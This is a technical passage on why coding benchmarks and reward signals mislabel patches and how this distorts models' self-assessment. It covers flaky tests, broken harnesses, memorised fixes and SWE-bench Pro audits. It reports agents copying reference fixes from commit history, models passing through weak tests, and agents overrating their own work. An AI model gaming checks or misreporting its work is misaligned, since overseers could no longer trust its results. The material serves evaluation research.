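The extra tests against false passes might also help self-assessment more than they helped coding. They lowered the pass rate on 143 tasks by about 13 points without noticeably changing the model's code. A model trained to predict the results would have to lower its stated probabilities on those tasks by about as much. Most of that reduction would be justified, since the two large models agreed that 96% of the patches rejected by the new tests were incorrect.

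## Flaky tests, broken environments and timeouts: failures that say nothing about the code

In SWE-Gym, the problem was what the tests checked. A correct patch can also fail a good test because a website was down, the machine ran out of memory or the grading program used the wrong command. The recorded outcome is 0 in each case, so a self-assessment reward penalizes the model for being confident in a correct patch. Some of these failures occur at random, while others affect every patch for a project.

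### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code. Some flaky tests depend on the order in which tests run. A test may rely on a setting that an earlier test left behind, and fail when a grader runs it alone. Others depend on timing, as when a test gives a background process one second to finish but the process needs two on a busy machine. Tests that contact a website fail when the connection drops.

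The cause of a flaky failure is often hard to find by reading the test. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examines 86 flaky tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The test code and log were enough to identify the cause for only 42% of them. A model that sees neither is even less likely to predict such a failure.

Flaky tests seem to be rare in SWE-bench Verified. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 patches by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. They ran the tests on each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. With four processors, only two patches got mixed verdicts, both on the same task from Sphinx, a tool for building documentation. Those two were also the only patches whose majority verdict changed when processor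 time was short. All the patches were for Django, Sphinx or Astropy, so other projects could be less stable. In Teleport, a Go program that controls access to servers, an intermittent crash made the gold patch fail in one of three runs.

Benchmark scores vary much more than this from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. But the agent makes a new attempt in each run, so the code itself can differ. That variation is not label noise, and regrading a patch would not remove it.

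### The arithmetic of reruns

Tiny failure rates add up in a large test suite. Suppose a task has 100 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs. A correct patch passes them all with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, so it fails at least one 9.5% of the time. At this rate, about 26% of correct patches would get a mix of passes and failures across three runs, far more than Ding and colleagues observed.

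A grader can run the suite three times and combine the results, but the best rule depends on what else it has to catch. Suppose a wrong patch has a *race condition*, a bug that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order, and passes 40% of the time:

| Rule for accepting a patch | Correct patch rejected | Patch with the race condition accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 9.5% | 40% |
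| At least two passes in three runs | 2.5% | 35% |
| At least one pass in three runs | 0.09% | 78% |
| Three passes in three runs | 26% | 6% |

Accepting a patch if any run passes almost eliminates false fails but nearly doubles the chance of accepting the wrong patch. Rerunning only the failures and stopping at the first pass has the same effect, so a developer can adopt this rule without meaning to. Under this rule, a model that had noticed the race condition would earn the most reward by stating a 78% chance of success.

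Voting on each test separately works better than voting on the whole suite. If each test must pass at least two of three runs, the tests reject a correct patch only about 0.03% of the time, because the same test would have to fail twice. The wrong patch still passes 35% of the time if only one test exposes its bug. If repeated runs of that test on the gold patch sometimes fail too, the test is probably flaky. If they never fail, the model's patch probably introduced the fault.

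### A scorer that failed 23 of 50 gold patches

Reruns are no use against a failure that happens every time. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wanted to score an agent after each of four rounds of revision on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. The official *harness*, the software that runs the tests and reads the results, grades finished patches in batches. They therefore wrote their own scorer, and tried it on the gold patches for 50 tasks before trusting it. It failed 23 of them, every time, for five reasons:

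| Cause | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The scorer used pytest for Django and SymPy, which have their own test commands | 9 |
| Test names did not match the names SWE-bench had recorded | 7 |
| An older version of pytest rejected an option | 3 |
| Colour codes in the output broke the program that read it | 3 |
| A test needed the network and hung without it | 1 |

Pytest is a common program for running Python tests, but Django uses `./tests/runtests.py` and SymPy uses `bin/test`. Older versions of pytest don't recognize the rejected option, `--no-header`, which only shortens the output. The colour codes are invisible characters that make words like "PASSED" appear green on a screen, but the scorer searched for plain text.

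The mismatched names arise when pytest runs one test on several inputs and generates a name for each case. If a generated name differs from the recorded one, a scorer that looks for the recorded name finds no result and counts the test as failed. It can therefore reject a correct patch over a small difference in naming.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept full blame for the wrong test commands, the rejected option and the colour codes, which caused 15 of the 23 failures. Their scorer used commands and log readers they had written themselves instead of importing the correct ones that SWE-bench supplies for each project. They consider the mismatched names partly a genuine problem with the benchmark, but warn that treating the 46% as its defect rate "would be simply wrong".

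To repair the scorer, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had pytest write its results to a structured file and matched the test names approximately. They also removed the Django and SymPy tasks and the one that needed the network, then added replacements to reach 55 tasks. Every gold patch in the new set passes. But the set contains only projects the scorer can handle, and they think it may be easier than SWE-bench Lite as a whole.

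More established evaluators also have to exclude tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI's description of how it runs the benchmark, lists 484 usable tasks out of 500. The other 16 do not run reliably on Epoch's machines, typically because a test needs network access or a project is incompatible with the specified versions of other software. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic later got all 500 working. At least one model run elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16 tasks Epoch excluded, which again suggests that much of the problem lies in the setup. Excluding the 16 tasks hardly affects scores. For example, GPT-5 Mini's result on the public leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8%.

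A harness that works today may stop working when the software around it changes. When Ding and colleagues used newly rebuilt environments, the majority verdict changed for 16 of the 1,929 patches, and eight of these changes coincided with differences in how pytest ran. In their original regrading, 23 old verdicts disagreed with all six new runs:

- Nine involved Sphinx tests that fetch a web page, which the new runs could not reach.
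- Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests for an Astropy task.
- Seven were on one Django task, had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine.

Stable disagreements were therefore more than ten times as common as mixed verdicts, and more reruns on the same machine would not have revealed any of these disagreements.

### Memory limits and timeouts

The resources available to a model can change both its score and the number of failures unrelated to its code. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In the strictest setting, each *container* (the isolated environment for one task) shut down if it exceeded the recommended allocation even for a moment. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting, 2.1% with three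 times the allocation and 0.5% with no limit.

Raising the allocation up to threefold reduced errors but did not clearly improve the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond threefold, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large statistics libraries when a leaner program would do. In a similar test on SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by just 1.54 points.

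Infrastructure failures can be much more common during training. About 16% of the early attempts sampled in the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) had at least one failure caused by the environment. Nearly full disks slowed the machines so much that timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of attempts. Separately, incorrect system settings caused wrong verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. The team first blamed the training algorithm for the slow progress. Repairs brought the overall error rate below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

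Code can cause a timeout as well as infrastructure. If a patch contains an infinite loop, or replaces a quick lookup with an hour-long search, the program will be unusable for the user too. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a training system that scores a timeout caused by the model's own infinite loop as an ordinary failure. Scoring such timeouts as failures can improve self-assessment, because a model can time its code and learn to be less confident in slow patches, but it can't learn anything useful about its code from a timeout caused by a full disk.

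The time limit may be arbitrary. *Code-A1* (2026) reports a ten-second limit, chosen to stop slow programs from holding up training. A correct program that needs twelve seconds would fail, though many users would accept the wait. For repository tasks, the model's patch can be compared with the gold patch. If the gold patch finishes in 20 seconds and the model's patch is still running on the same machine after ten minutes, the model's code is probably at fault. If both time out, the machine or the limit is the more likely cause.

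### What the model learns from each failure

None of these experiments rewarded self-assessment, so the effects on it are inferred from the Brier reward. With the 100 slightly flaky tests above, a patch that is certainly correct passes 90.5% of the time. The model gets the highest average reward for such a patch by outputting a probability of 0.905, and outputting 1 lowers that average by 0.009. Wrong patches that always fail are unaffected, so the probabilities that maximize the average reward range from 0 to 0.905 instead of from 0 to 1. A developer who knows the failure rate can correct for this by dividing the model's probabilities by 0.905.

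The correction is harder if the failure rate varies. With 1,000 tests of the same kind, 63% of correct patches would fail. A model could then learn to be less confident in its work on projects with large test suites, even though those suites give it more ways to check it.

A deterministic fault trains a model to give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose someone trained a model with Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' original scorer. Every patch for a Django or SymPy task would fail, even a correct one, so the model would get the most reward by always stating 0 on those tasks. It could identify them without any information about the hidden tests, because the project's name is visible. The result could be a model that rates Django developers' working code as broken.

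As with the never-solved tasks in SWE-Gym, the same fault would cause little direct harm under a coding reward. A team could therefore use a faulty harness to train a model to write code, see reasonable progress, and run into trouble only after adding a self-assessment reward.

### Comparing the remedies

Running the gold patch before training finds many deterministic faults. *Scaling Agentic RL* describes how Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training environments, checked several public collections. The company retried failing gold patches up to ten times and ran the tests with no patch. It kept 4,522 of R2E-Gym's 4,578 tasks and dropped most of the others because their tests depend on timing or the network. It dropped 15% of the tasks in Scale-SWE and more than half of those in Multi-SWE. Some Multi-SWE tasks counted as solved without any change to the code, so running the tests without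 a patch can reveal false passes that running the gold patch would miss.

Retries help distinguish a broken task from a flaky one, but a flaky task should not stay in the set just because its gold patch eventually passes. Prime Intellect also made independent second passes to find unstable tasks. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes a stricter filter, which keeps a task only if the gold patch gives identical test results in three separate containers. Even so, the gold patch for the task with 100 slightly flaky tests would pass all three runs 74% of the time, and the task would stay in the set.

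A harness can also work for the gold patch and fail for other correct patches. Projects written in Go often download libraries when their tests run. To grade such projects offline, Ding and colleagues reconstructed a store of libraries containing only what the gold patch needs, a method used in a public training tool. The gold patch passed on all 11 tasks they tried, but six of 15 other patches that had passed with their own libraries failed. In one task, three models had each added a version of a library that was missing from the store. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they were at risk, so the figures do not show how common the problem is. The failures are still a reason for developers to test a harness on correct patches other than the gold one. Version 2 of SWE-bench Pro avoids this fault by grading with network access.

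For failures that appear only during training, a developer can leave the result unscored. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes tasks from training when their containers fail to start, and *ClawGym II* (2026) discards attempts with explicit environment failures, such as connection errors. *Code-A1* instead gives a reward of zero after five failed retries, because equal rewards within a group produce no update. That works only if the failure affects the whole group and the program sets the final reward to zero, rather than recording a failed test and then calculating the Brier reward.

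The developer has to discard a faulty result before GRPO calculates the group's mean, as *Explore More, Drift Less* points out. Suppose eight attempts all state a 0.9 probability of passing, seven pass, and a server crash makes the eighth fail. The seven each get a reward of 0.99 and the eighth gets 0.19, so the mean is 0.89. If the developer discards the eighth attempt only after GRPO calculates the mean, the other seven appear better than average and training reinforces them only because of the crash. If the developer discards it beforehand, the remaining rewards are all equal and training reinforces none of the attempts.

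Leaving results unscored can also introduce error. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts pass, and six that would have failed anyway crash. Discarding those six raises the apparent pass rate from 50% to 53%, and a model trained on the remaining results would become slightly overconfident. A model's own code can also crash the environment, and according to *Explore More, Drift Less*, there is no known way to determine exactly what is to blame when that code runs alongside the environment's own processes. It therefore seems safest to discard a result only when evidence from outside the attempt points to a fault, such as other attempts failing on the same server, and to count the remaining crashes as failures.

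## GPT-5.2 and remembered fixes: when a model recalls the answer the tests expect

A model can pass a task because the fix was in its training data. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and developers train language models on the same projects, often on versions that already include the fixes. Researchers call it *contamination* when a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in a model's training data.

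A remembered fix usually works, so a passing test result is accurate. Remembered fixes are still a problem for self-assessment, because the model can be right about its patch without having examined it. Most users bring tasks with no published fix, so the model can't rely on memory for them.

### The parameter in django-14725

OpenAI also looked for contamination in the audit that found so many over-strict tests. An early sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes a mention of an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and a prediction that hidden tests will check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information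 from the release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also checked that the questions had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task's text for at least some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from an Astropy fix word for word.

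This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model could reproduce. A model that can recite a fix under questioning might have solved the task without remembering the fix.

Recall can also be inexact. In django-11451, Django's login function should skip a database query when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 recalled the two added lines, which make the function return early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 labelled its version approximate and put the lines at the top of the function. The gold patch puts them after a step that looks for the username under a project's own field name. With the recalled version, a program that passes an email address under its own field name could never log anyone in. A model that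 was 95% confident because it remembered those two lines would be wrong, and one test with an email address would have revealed the error.

### Memory or the obvious fix

A model can also produce the gold patch without remembering it. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches that would pass the tests, this time without showing it any of the gold patch. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 (31%) matched the gold patch. When the prompt included the start of the gold patch as the fix to avoid, only 6 of 141 (4%) matched it.

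Rajan's explanation for the 31%, which may look like recall, is that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix. The model had also seen the fail-to-pass tests, which narrowed its options. It named one of its patches "Early return on missing credentials (issue's suggestion)", so the idea for that one probably came from the issue.

A bug can leave little choice about how to fix it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes an Astropy task in which a function filled part of a matrix with the number 1 instead of the contents of a variable called `right`. The gold patch replaces the 1 with `right`. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both made this change in their first edit, as would most programmers who found the line.

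*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes detecting remembered solutions by having a model solve the same task several times in separate sessions. The theory is that a model that remembers the solution gives the same answer every time, while one that reasons gives varied answers. By this test, the Astropy fix would probably look memorized even if the model had worked it out afresh in every session.

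A patch that looks different from the gold patch doesn't rule out memorization either. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compares 204 passing patches with the original fixes and finds that 44 share no line with them. It reports no strong evidence of memorization but says such comparisons cannot rule it out. A model may remember the idea behind a fix and write different code for it, and in django-14725 it only had to remember one name.

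### Comparing familiar tasks with new ones

Better evidence comes from comparing tasks a model could have seen with similar ones it probably has not. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only an issue and the project's name and asked which file needed changing. The best model, o3, was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. No model exceeded 56% on issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. Accuracy was also lower on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects.

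Some of this advantage comes from general knowledge of how a project is organized, which would also help a user with a new Django bug. Liang and colleagues therefore tested whether models remembered particular fixes. They gave models the code leading up to each change. On 12% to 32% of the tasks, the models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. They did not repeat this test on newer tasks, so some of the matches may be changes that were easy to guess.

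Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects instead. Their software renames files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and translates the model's commands back before running them. It also reorders and rewrites some of the code without changing how the code behaves. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the success rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. They tested the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of 110 tasks newer than the model, both with and without the disguise.

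Chen and colleagues take the second result as proof that the disguise doesn't in itself make tasks harder. But GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could hide a drop that small. The disguise may also remove useful information, since the name `QuerySet` describes what the class does, unlike `LedgerSuite`.

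In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) identified fixes that were probably in a model's training data by checking whether they were still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. They then removed the tasks with those fixes and recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The largest fall was for an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, from 70.4% on all 500 tasks to 62.1% on the remaining 174. The remaining tasks include a higher proportion of hard ones, which explains part of the fall. With the original mix of difficulty, the agent would have scored about 65%.

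A model can fail a task even if it saw the fix in training. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten submissions failed, even though the fixes were probably in the training data. In 16 of those tasks, the models changed the wrong part of the code.

Removing such tasks also had a smaller effect on newer models, changing the score by 42.5% for a model from 2023 and by 5.2% for one from 2025. Some new models may still remember more fixes than older ones but rely on them less often. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), where models rebuild public projects from a specification, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had between 24 and 30 tasks on which more than half of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. Eight other models had no such tasks.

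### Copying from the project's history

An agent can also look up the answer. Projects on GitHub use Git, a program that records every change, and a task's container may include changes made after the bug was reported. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. Before editing anything, the agent looked for the original fix by searching the history once by issue number, and opened the change it found.

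*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measures how much access to the reference fixes can raise scores. Its containers for projects in languages other than Python still held the later commit history, which included those fixes. After the researchers removed that history, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the commit history.

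A model that copies a fix has very good reason to be confident in it. Looking through the history is also normal engineering, and a user whose bug already has a published fix would be glad if the model found it. But rewarding the model for confidence after copying gives it no practice at judging code it wrote itself.

A developer can at least detect copying from the record of commands the agent ran. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars agents from fetching web pages and reading the history. Where an agent's settings cannot enforce the ban on reading the history, it marks a successful run as failed if the record contains a history command. That is reasonable for a benchmark score, but it would create a false fail under a self-assessment reward. Discarding the run would avoid this. Better still, the developer can delete the history and leave only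 the buggy version of the code, as the vulnerability benchmark does by default. According to its report, web search leads to the same fixes, so deleting the history is not enough.

### What a self-assessment reward does with recall

None of these studies rewarded models for stating their confidence, so the effects on self-assessment are again inferences from the Brier reward.

Suppose a model remembers a fix well enough that all eight of its attempts pass. Every attempt then gets the same coding reward, so the model learns nothing from this group, just as when every attempt fails. The Brier reward can still differ between attempts. If the model recognises the task in one attempt and states 0.95, it gets a reward of 0.9975. If it reads the patch critically in another, finds a case the patch might not handle and states 0.7, it gets 0.91. Training favours the first attempt. That is correct on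 remembered tasks, where high confidence is accurate, but the confidence comes from recognising the task, and examining the patch only lowered the reward.

Ordinary measures of calibration can hide the result. In this invented example, a model states an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks:

| Tasks (invented figures) | Number | Average stated chance | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 50 | 80% | 48 (96%) |
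| New | 50 | 80% | 32 (64%) |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80 (80%) |

The model looks perfectly calibrated over the whole set because two errors cancel out. It is overconfident by 16 points on the new tasks, which are the ones that resemble a user's work, and underconfident by 16 points on the remembered tasks.

The gap could well be smaller in practice. The Claude 4 Sonnet agent that Wu and colleagues rescored passed 70% of all tasks and 62% of those it had probably not seen. If it had put its chance of passing at 70% on every task, it would have been about 8 points overconfident on the unseen ones, with about 3 of those points arising because the unseen tasks were harder.

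The Brier reward does give the model in the table an incentive to improve. If it can tell the two kinds of task apart, it earns 0.0256 more per statement by stating 96% on the remembered tasks and 64% on the new ones, which would make it calibrated on both. Whether a model can tell them apart is uncertain, because familiarity is a matter of degree. If a model was trained on a lot of Django code, a new Django issue may resemble that code even though the fix was not in the training data.

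The reward can only correct overconfidence on new tasks if the training set contains some. If the model remembers every fix in the set, it can state 96% confidence each time without reading its patch and lose almost no reward. Training would then not show whether it can judge unfamiliar code. If it also stated 96% on the new tasks in the table, it would be overconfident by 32 percentage points.

Memory also changes what a model learns from over-strict tests. Two models might judge code equally well, but on django-14725, the one that remembers the name `edit_only` would pass and learn to be confident, while the one that doesn't know it would learn to doubt a working patch.

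### Private tasks, newer tasks and separate figures

OpenAI recommends benchmarks that experts write privately, so that neither the issue nor the fix is ever public. Private tasks give the cleanest measurement because a model can't remember the fix or look it up. But they are expensive, and training requires far more of them than a benchmark does. Training runs also often repeat the same task several times, so a model could come to recognise even a private one. A developer would therefore need to keep some private tasks out of training and measure calibration only on those.

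Tasks newer than the model's training data are easier to obtain, because public projects keep producing them. Chen and colleagues note that collections of such tasks remain small and cover fewer types of issue. They also may not work for the next model, which may have trained on the fixes. Because the fixes are already public, agents must have no access to the web or the repository's later history. Differences in difficulty also complicate comparisons with older tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17% of the newer tasks, so a model could be more overconfident on the newer set just because it is harder.

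The easiest remedy is to report calibration separately for tasks the model probably remembers. Anthropic has done something similar with scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that the company screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged tasks from Opus 4.7's main results.

If a developer flags tasks on which the model's patch resembles the gold patch, nearly all the flagged attempts will be successes, including small fixes that the model worked out for itself. Removing them lowers the pass rate among the remaining tasks and makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Flagging by date, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on how the model performed, but it also flags some fixes that the model saw and forgot.

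The small number of tasks is another limitation. Dividing Wu and colleagues' 174 unseen tasks among ten confidence levels leaves about 17 per level. If the true pass rate is 80%, the observed rate for 17 tasks will typically be off by about 10 points. For all 174, the typical error is about 3 points, small enough to detect the 16-point gap in the invented example.

Reporting separate figures only reveals overconfidence, and the model still trains on the same tasks. To change what it learns, a developer could reward the code on every task but score the stated probability only on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen. Most of the training set would remain useful for coding, but the model would have fewer examples for learning self-assessment.

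## SWE-bench Pro: agents' confidence measured against faulty tests

Most of the studies so far graded code, so they bear on self-assessment only by inference. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence directly. On 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents' average estimate of the chance that a finished patch was correct ranged from 61% to 77% across models, but only 22% to 35% of the patches passed the hidden tests. Five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so some of the apparent overconfidence may be justified confidence in patches that the tests wrongly rejected.

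### Predictions and pass rates

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each task comes with a problem statement and a list of requirements and new interfaces. In Kaddour and colleagues' sample, the average task required changes to 107 lines in about four files.

Three models attempted each task. A second agent, running on the model that wrote the patch, then read the task and the patch, explored the patched project and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It had read-only access so that it could not look up test results. Unlike in the usual self-assessment, the second agent had not written the patch and could not test it. A model assessing its own work at the end of its session might do better.

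| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The agents were overconfident more often than underconfident. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%. Gemini was the most extreme, predicting an average 99% chance of success when asked before starting work.

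Such predictions would earn a poor Brier reward, averaging 0.60 for GPT's assessments of finished patches, 0.35 for Gemini's and 0.64 for Claude's. If each model ignored the patch and always stated its own pass rate, the averages would be 0.77, 0.83 and 0.80. But a constant prediction wouldn't help a user decide which patches to read closely. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which answers are more likely to be right.

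### Telling passes from failures

Kaddour and colleagues therefore also measured *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Like the score for models judging their own MBPP solutions, it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failing one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

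| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work on the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After reading the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After searching the patch for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Reading the patch did not help the agents predict its result. All three models predicted slightly better before they had a patch, but with only 22 to 35 passes per model, none of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for GPT's 0.58, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

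Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode policy in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because it would be hard to know the exact setting name the browser engine expects. After reading a patch that looked sensible, the assessing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

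Estimates made partway through the work were no more informative. By the three-quarter mark, Claude's average estimate had fallen to 17%, well below its pass rate, but it had fallen about as much for attempts that later passed as for those that failed.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

The simplest remedy tested was a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability, instead of just asking whether the patch was correct. The average prediction fell by 12 to 15 points. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The search more than doubled the cost of an assessment, from $0.23 to $0.52.

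Sometimes the agent that searched for bugs found a real one. In a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, a patch added a new identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. An ordinary assessment gave the patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. The agent searching for bugs had given it a 25% chance, after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier out of the result.

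For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates almost equally on passing patches (11 points) and failing ones (12 points), so discrimination did not improve. Rescaling GPT's original estimates reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01. The estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones for both Gemini (18 points and 5) and Claude (16 points and 8). This suggests that the search turned up useful evidence, but neither difference is statistically significant.

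### Later models

Newer measurements on other benchmarks are mixed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own work without seeing the tests on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by an average of 20 percentage points, and their self-assigned scores had little to do with how well they had done on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, in several cases giving itself scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%.

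Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This could be a real change from earlier models, but Opus 5's accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, which left little room to overrate itself. It still overrated itself when the work went badly. On the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

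These figures aren't directly comparable with those for SWE-bench Pro, because the agents estimated a score rather than the probability of passing every test. They were also assessing their own work in the same session.

More information can make confidence better at separating successful attempts from failed ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.775 to 0.846 across four models on SWE-bench Verified, using a method that bases confidence on a store of past attempts. That is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 for finished patches in SWE-bench Pro. Some of the difference may come from the benchmark, though, because knowing which Verified tasks have suspect tests is enough to predict the results well, as a calculation below shows.

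### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after finding that its tests rejected many correct fixes, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. It had run an automated filter over the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents investigated each task in its own environment, running tests and comparing failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

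OpenAI sorted the defects into four types: over-strict tests, low-coverage tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Without those tasks, the totals are close, at about 25% and 23%. Correct patches probably fail in most of the remaining tasks, but the match isn't exact because the engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels.

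Neither count covers the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. Aggarwal and Hu had two model judges read every task, and flagged 258 (35%) for tests that would reject some reasonable fix. They had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges were wrong. They also didn't rerun any failed Pro patches with looser tests, although they had done this for SWE-bench Verified.

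Models can still pass some broken tasks. By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best pass rate on the 731 tasks was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no patch could pass them, the best rate could not have exceeded 70%. Some models must have passed broken tasks by making the same choices as the maintainers, exploiting weak tests, remembering the fix or looking it up.

### Why SWE-bench Pro V2 has a much higher count

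Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. That makes 480, or 66%, roughly twice OpenAI's estimate. The main reason is that they counted any task that needed its own repair, including changes to the software that runs the tests and reads the results. They counted each task once, under its main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Effect on grading |
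|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct patches can fail |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 | Correct patches can fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches can fail |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Wrong patches can pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | |

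More than half of the 480 tasks are in the first row, and most of those don't fit any of OpenAI's four types. On 223 of these tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files. The old scripts often ran a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted, so the machine could run out of memory or time before reaching them. Changing a script to run only the relevant tests was sensible even if the old version had never failed a correct patch. All 480 tasks therefore needed maintenance, but not all of them are known to have graded a patch wrongly.

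Dan and colleagues also ran two automated audits, which flagged 200 tasks, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI's agent-assisted review. Engineers checked the audits' flagged tasks and left 43 unchanged, repaired 68 and removed 89. Most of the other repairs came from a final review of the whole set.

Some grading faults affected real attempts. In a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, a complete patch also has to update an example configuration file. The hidden tests change the same file, and the old grader could not apply them over the agent's edit. Faults of this kind made 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and another model fail, and none failed this way after the repair.

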